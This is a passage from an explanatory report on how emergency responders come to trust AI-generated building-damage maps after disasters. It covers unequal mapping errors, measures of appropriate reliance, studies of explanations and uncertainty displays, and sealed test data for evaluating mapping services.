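Responders lose an hour to a false alarm and learn of the mistake at once. A false "no damage" harms the people in the building, and the agency may never hear about it, because the residents may not know that a map exists or that it lists their house as sound. If anyone had used Microsoft's map to allocate emergency dialysis in Türkiye, its errors would have harmed patients of the four damaged centres.

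These errors are unlikely to affect everyone equally. Microsoft's published totals for Jamaica and Madagascar count only buildings larger than 50 m², which leaves out the smallest homes. HASTE assigns damage to known footprints, so it omits recent or informal settlements missing from the base map. In the Turkish study, Microsoft's footprints sometimes merged several small buildings into one outline with a single damage figure. A system that mainly detects severe damage, like UNOSAT's, will tend to miss homes that are standing but unfit to live in.

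Manzini and colleagues warn that releasing CLARKE's output without expert review could amount to negligent misrepresentation, which would make developers liable for resulting harm. This risk gives developers a reason to check their maps. It may do less for a household left off a map, because the household would first have to discover that the omission was the reason it received no help.

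## How responders decide how far to trust a damage map

Emergency managers must decide how much to rely on a damage map, usually without knowing how accurate it is. Their trust is calibrated when they rely more on accurate maps and less on inaccurate ones. When trust is poorly calibrated, a team may follow a wrong map and drive past a collapsed house, or ignore a right one and search streets where nothing fell. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces the idea of calibrated trust to research on industrial automation, where designers wanted to help operators decide when to rely on their tools. Researchers usually test calibration by varying a system's reliability and measuring how much people rely on it.

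No published experiment appears to have tested how professional responders decide how far to trust a damage map. The evidence consists of a few accounts of what responders say and do, one experiment in which members of the public graded satellite images, and studies of people taking other kinds of advice from AI.

### Measuring reliance

In a typical experiment, a participant makes a decision alone, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. The informative cases are those where the advice conflicts with the first decision. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) separates the conflicts in which the advice was right from those in which it was wrong, which gives two rates:

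rate of following correct advice = switches to correct advice / conflicts where the advice was right

rate of following incorrect advice = switches to incorrect advice / conflicts where the advice was wrong

Suppose two teams each sort houses into damaged and undamaged, and a map disagrees with each team about 100 houses. For each team, the map is right about 60 of those houses and wrong about 40.

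| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched where the map was right | 45 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Switched where the map was wrong | 30 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Rate of following correct advice | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Rate of following incorrect advice | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Final grades correct | 55 | 75 |

Team A follows the map three times in four, whether or not the map is right, and grades fewer buildings correctly than the map alone, which gets 60 right. Team B gets more right than the map does. A researcher who counted only how often each team agreed with the map would miss this difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out this problem in studies that measure only agreement.

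The two rates suit a grading task better than a search. If 10% of the buildings marked intact are damaged, and missing a damaged building is as bad as making 20 wasted visits, a team should visit them all, even though about nine in ten will be sound. A researcher who scored each visit separately would count those nine as cases of ignoring correct advice. An experiment on damage maps would have to judge whether the team's plan was sensible given what it knew.

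### Rare disasters and late feedback

People can learn how reliable a tool is if they use it often and see the results. In the experiment behind *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), participants used a threat detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable to search images from four simulated drones, and rated their trust in it after every trial. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes a similar experiment, in which 130 people looked for a human figure in drone images of 100 sites while also doing a tracking task. After each site, they learned whether the detector had been right.

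The experiment's aerial images and divided attention resemble disaster work, but its participants got far more feedback than emergency managers do. Each participant learned the correct answer 100 times in one session. An emergency manager may see one damage map in several years and never learn the true condition of most buildings on it, especially those marked intact.

Responders' experience with damage maps in one disaster may mislead them in the next. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) defines calibrated trust as trust that matches a system's capability under the conditions its users face, and those conditions change with every disaster. A responder who learned to trust Microsoft's scene-by-scene method in Rolling Fork, where its recall was 80%, would have trusted it too much for health facilities in Türkiye, where its recall was 43%.

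When people get no feedback on a model's accuracy, they look for another way to judge it. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, had online participants predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. The first 20 cases were ones most people feel confident about, and the model agreed with the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. Participants never learned whether the model was right. In the next ten cases, how much they relied on the model depended significantly on how often it had agreed with them earlier.

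Although this finding comes from dating, it probably carries over to disaster response, because people without other information will naturally check a map against their own beliefs. This check can work if the person's errors and the model's are independent. Lu and Yin warn that it also leads people to over-rely on models that share their biases. If an analyst and a damage model both miss a collapse under an unbroken roof, their assessments will match, and the analyst may trust the model more as a result.

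Responders can learn more from field experience where a hazard returns every year. Utkar (2026), in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, describes Australian response teams that used computer vision on satellite and drone images to detect early signs of fire. The teams grew more confident in the system as they compared its output with conditions on the ground over several fire seasons. Utkar writes for Omdena, a company involved in such projects, and gives no measurements, so it is unclear whether the teams' confidence came to match the system's accuracy. It is also easier to learn how far to trust fire detection than damage mapping, because the same teams watch the same forests each season and a fire that the system misses will usually become obvious.

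### What practitioners ask about

The closest evidence on damage maps comes from the Texas A&M drone system. Manzini and colleagues trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies on the limits of aerial images, which way the model tends to err, its data formats and how to request a deployment. The researchers were surprised that the practitioners asked only one question about the model's evaluation. They mainly wanted the output to fit their existing workflows and match the data products their agencies already used. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, 9 expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, 11 said maybe and 1 said no.

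Manzini and colleagues found that operators cared about making faster and better decisions. They conclude that the usual measures of success don't match practice, and they call for new ones. A manager can't use a macro F1 score to decide which streets to search, and a map that nobody can open is useless however accurate it is. People who plan to act on the model's output still have good reason to ask about its accuracy, since its macro F1 on unseen disasters was 0.511.

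The more charitable reading seems more likely, since the trainers had already explained the model's limits and researchers were inspecting every output before release. Neither the number of questions nor the survey is enough to confirm this. In the survey, 70 of the 91 didn't answer, and it measured intended use, not trust. A practitioner who intends to use a map may trust it only as a rough guide.

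Emergency managers raise accuracy in other settings. In workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations, Greenberg and Anderson (2026, *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*) found that officials lacked confidence in the accuracy and reliability of current AI models. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) also reports that most US practitioners in its workshops were cautious, with transparency and bias among their concerns. These discussions covered AI in general, including language models, while the people at the drone training had come to learn about one tool. The groups agreed about workflow. Participants from every type of jurisdiction told Greenberg and Anderson that their existing systems had trouble exchanging data.

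Responders' caution about AI in a workshop is weak evidence of how they will act in a disaster. A manager who distrusts AI in principle may still follow a damage map on the first night if it is the only one available.

### An experiment with satellite images

Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*, measured reliance on damage grades directly. They recruited 60 members of the public online and gave them a short training in grading damage from satellite images. Each participant then assessed four image pairs from disasters such as Hurricane Florence and the Santa Rosa fire, in five stages:

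1. The participant graded the images alone.
2. The AI's damage grade appeared.
3. Marks showed where the AI had supposedly found damage.
4. Short notes explained each mark.
5. An overall explanation justified the grade.

The "AI" grades and explanations actually came from people in an earlier study, which let the researchers choose which ones would be wrong. Each participant saw one wrong grade. With three of the four styles of explanation, accuracy fell between the second stage and the last, as participants gave up correct grades to agree with the wrong one. Participants relied less on the wrong grade when the explanation made a causal argument for the damage. One participant disagreed with the reasoning and became more confident in their original answer.

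Causal explanations had the opposite effect when the grade was right but the marks were in the wrong place. Participants then moved their own markers to the wrong place more often than with two of the other styles, and became more confident. A damage map that grades a street correctly but marks the wrong house can send a team to the wrong address.

The advantage of causal explanations is less certain than the statistics suggest. Only 15 people saw each combination of explanation and error, and all 15 saw the same images. The causal explanation of a wrong grade always came with a scene from the Santa Rosa fire, while the other explanations came with scenes from Hurricane Florence or the Midwest floods. Fire damage is often easy to recognise, so participants may have spotted that error more easily. Accuracy did rise sharply when the explanatory notes appeared, which is some evidence that the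 explanation itself helped. The more dependable result is that laypeople often gave up a correct reading of a satellite image because they believed an AI disagreed. The study included no trained analysts, who may be harder to sway.

### Do people notice unfamiliar cases?

People sometimes rely on a model more when a case looks unlike its training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this with two tasks on predicting whether defendants would reoffend and one on guessing a person's profession from a short biography. In the reoffending tasks, participants agreed with wrong predictions less often when the cases were unlike the training data, but in the biography task they agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar cases. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) cites another experiment,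 by Chiang and Yin, in which people relied on a model more on unfamiliar data, where it was less accurate.

The results conflict, and none of the tasks is similar enough to damage mapping to show which results would apply to it. Responders always know that the disaster is new, but they may not know which disasters the model was trained on, or that snow and tiled roofs can cause it to make errors.

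Warning people when an input is unlike a model's training data can help them correct its prediction. *Warnings and Endorsements* reports experiments in which participants adjusted an algorithm's predictions, which needed larger corrections for such unfamiliar inputs. Participants who saw both familiar and unfamiliar inputs made adjustments that were too similar across the two. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind of input. A warning on unfamiliar inputs reduced this distance by 35% on average, an endorsement of familiar ones reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%.

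A mapping service could give such a warning on the first day without a detector, because it knows whether its training data included the hazard, the country and the sensor. But the warnings in the experiment helped people tell one case from another. A warning about a whole map can't help a team choose between two streets, although it can make the team more careful overall. To help with that choice, the service would need to issue warnings for particular districts, and the methods for producing those are much less reliable than the experiment's simple check of input values.

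### Explanations and uncertainty on the map

Explanations of AI output have mixed effects in other fields. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), highlighting the AI's path through a maze reduced over-reliance on its answers when the mazes were hard. In the lending task of *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed 62.0% of incorrect recommendations without an explanation, 62.5% when they saw which features mattered, and 70.9% when the explanation was a predicted outcome. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make decisions more accurate.

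An explanation may help when it makes a mistake easy to check, which would reconcile these results. Anyone can follow a highlighted path and see whether it runs into a wall, but a borrower's predicted default is just another output of the same system. By this reasoning, an outline around a missing piece of roof should help an analyst catch a false alarm, but it would not help with damage that the image doesn't show.

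There is less evidence on the effects of showing uncertainty. Kübler, Richter and Fabrikant (2020), in *Against All Odds*, asked participants to choose a house to buy using maps with hazard predictions. Their choices depended on whether the map showed uncertainty and on whether it did so by colour value, focus or texture. The design of a map can therefore change decisions, though not necessarily for the better. House buyers also have more time to decide than a search team, which may have only minutes.

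Showing doubt may also make a map less attractive. In *Agentic Hazard Mapper* (2026), 20 of 24 participants preferred AI-made hazard maps to official municipal ones, and participants praised their clear labels and fewer confusing categories. Three of the 20 had at first raised concerns about the reliability of AI-made maps. The study measured preference, not reliance, but it suggests people can come to favour a clear map without learning anything about its accuracy. Adding categories for doubtful and hidden buildings makes a map somewhat less clear, but this is probably worthwhile if the extra categories lead to a different action, such as sending a drone.

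Even then, a map of the model's confidence would steer people away from its confident mistakes.

### Error rates, their direction and known failures

People respond to accuracy figures. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, participants learned that the model had been right in 50% or 80% of the first cases. Their reliance on it then depended mostly on this figure and no longer much on how often the model had agreed with them. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) examined both the accuracy people are told and the accuracy they observe, and both can affect trust.

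A published error rate is one of the more promising aids for responders, but a misleading one is dangerous. A list of results by disaster would let responders see how much accuracy varies, which an average would hide, and look for the past event most similar to theirs. UN Global Pulse reported agreement with manual maps separately for Hurricane Melissa, but such a figure is available only after analysts have finished their own maps. Until then, the mapping service would have to quote the error rate from a hand-checked sample.

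The service should also name the reference labels, because Manzini and colleagues found that drone and satellite labels often differ. A figure tied to a decision would be more useful than F1. For Montego Bay, a service could have stated that about 17 of every 100 buildings marked intact had visible damage, which a team leader can weigh against the effort of a visit.

Responders can decide which labels to doubt if they know the direction of a model's errors. If a model tends to underestimate damage, a "destroyed" label deserves more trust than an "intact" one. The Texas A&M training included this information, but no experiment appears to have tested whether it improves decisions. The direction can also reverse, as it did in the Joplin tests when the training disasters changed, so responders who rely on the direction seen in past disasters could correct the map the wrong way.

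Another option is to train responders on known failures. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag) proposes having people solve selected examples, so that they learn where an AI is strong or weak and can generalise to new cases. A course for responders could include shifted footprints, tree shadows and collapsed floors under intact roofs. These failures have physical causes that recur in many disasters, so the lessons should last longer than a remembered accuracy figure. The course can't cover a failure that nobody has seen yet. Time is also a constraint. Greenberg and Anderson note that more than half of local US emergency management agencies have at most one full-time employee.

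### Sealed tests on private data

Most responders can't evaluate a model themselves, so they have to rely on someone else's test. Cioppa and colleagues argue that the value of a test depends on how much of the test data the developer had seen. In their view, users have little reason to believe the score if the developer had both the images and the labels, more reason if the developer had only the images, as in many competitions, and the most reason if the developer had seen neither.

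Their proposal for permanently secret test data, which they call "golden samples", fits this last case. Even the scores have to be rationed, because each one reveals a little about the hidden labels. Cioppa and colleagues give the possible leakage as growing in proportion to

s / √n

where s is the number of submissions and n the number of test samples. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 cuts the possible leakage per submission to a tenth. They cite a warning from the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning competition, where developers had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks.

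In a sealed exam, which is a more open alternative, developers freeze their systems in advance, an independent party runs them all on new data, and the organisers then publish the data so that others can check the result. Cioppa and colleagues think this suits a damage-mapping competition, but they prefer data that stay secret when an agency is buying a service. They consider it most dangerous to buy based on public leaderboards or a vendor's own scores, which they describe as common in business. Secret data also have drawbacks, because somebody must pay for images and labels, and outsiders can't check whether the labels are good.

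PreventionWeb's *Cultivating trust in AI for disaster management* recommends independent evaluation and public reporting. Its example is Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones, which reportedly reached people inconsistently during the 2023 Turkish earthquakes. Google published too little for outsiders to tell whether the system had failed and, if so, at which step.

A sealed test prevents developers from tuning a model to the answers, but it doesn't make the next disaster resemble the test. Cioppa and colleagues' own view that nobody can predict performance on a new dataset sits awkwardly with very high confidence in a private score. Suppose the test covers k disasters and the next one is, in effect, another draw from the same source. The chance that the model does worse on it than on every disaster in the test is then

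1 / (k + 1)

ignoring ties. With four disasters this is 20%, and with 19 it is 5%. Thousands more buildings from the same four disasters would leave it at 20%. If the next disaster is of a new kind, even this figure is too optimistic.

New disasters could supply the missing tests. A service could freeze its model and archive the first map it sends out, and an independent body could score that map months later against ground inspections. The inspectors would have to visit buildings marked intact as well as those marked damaged. The score would come too late for that response, but it would show responders in the next one how the model performed on a disaster that nobody could have tuned it to.
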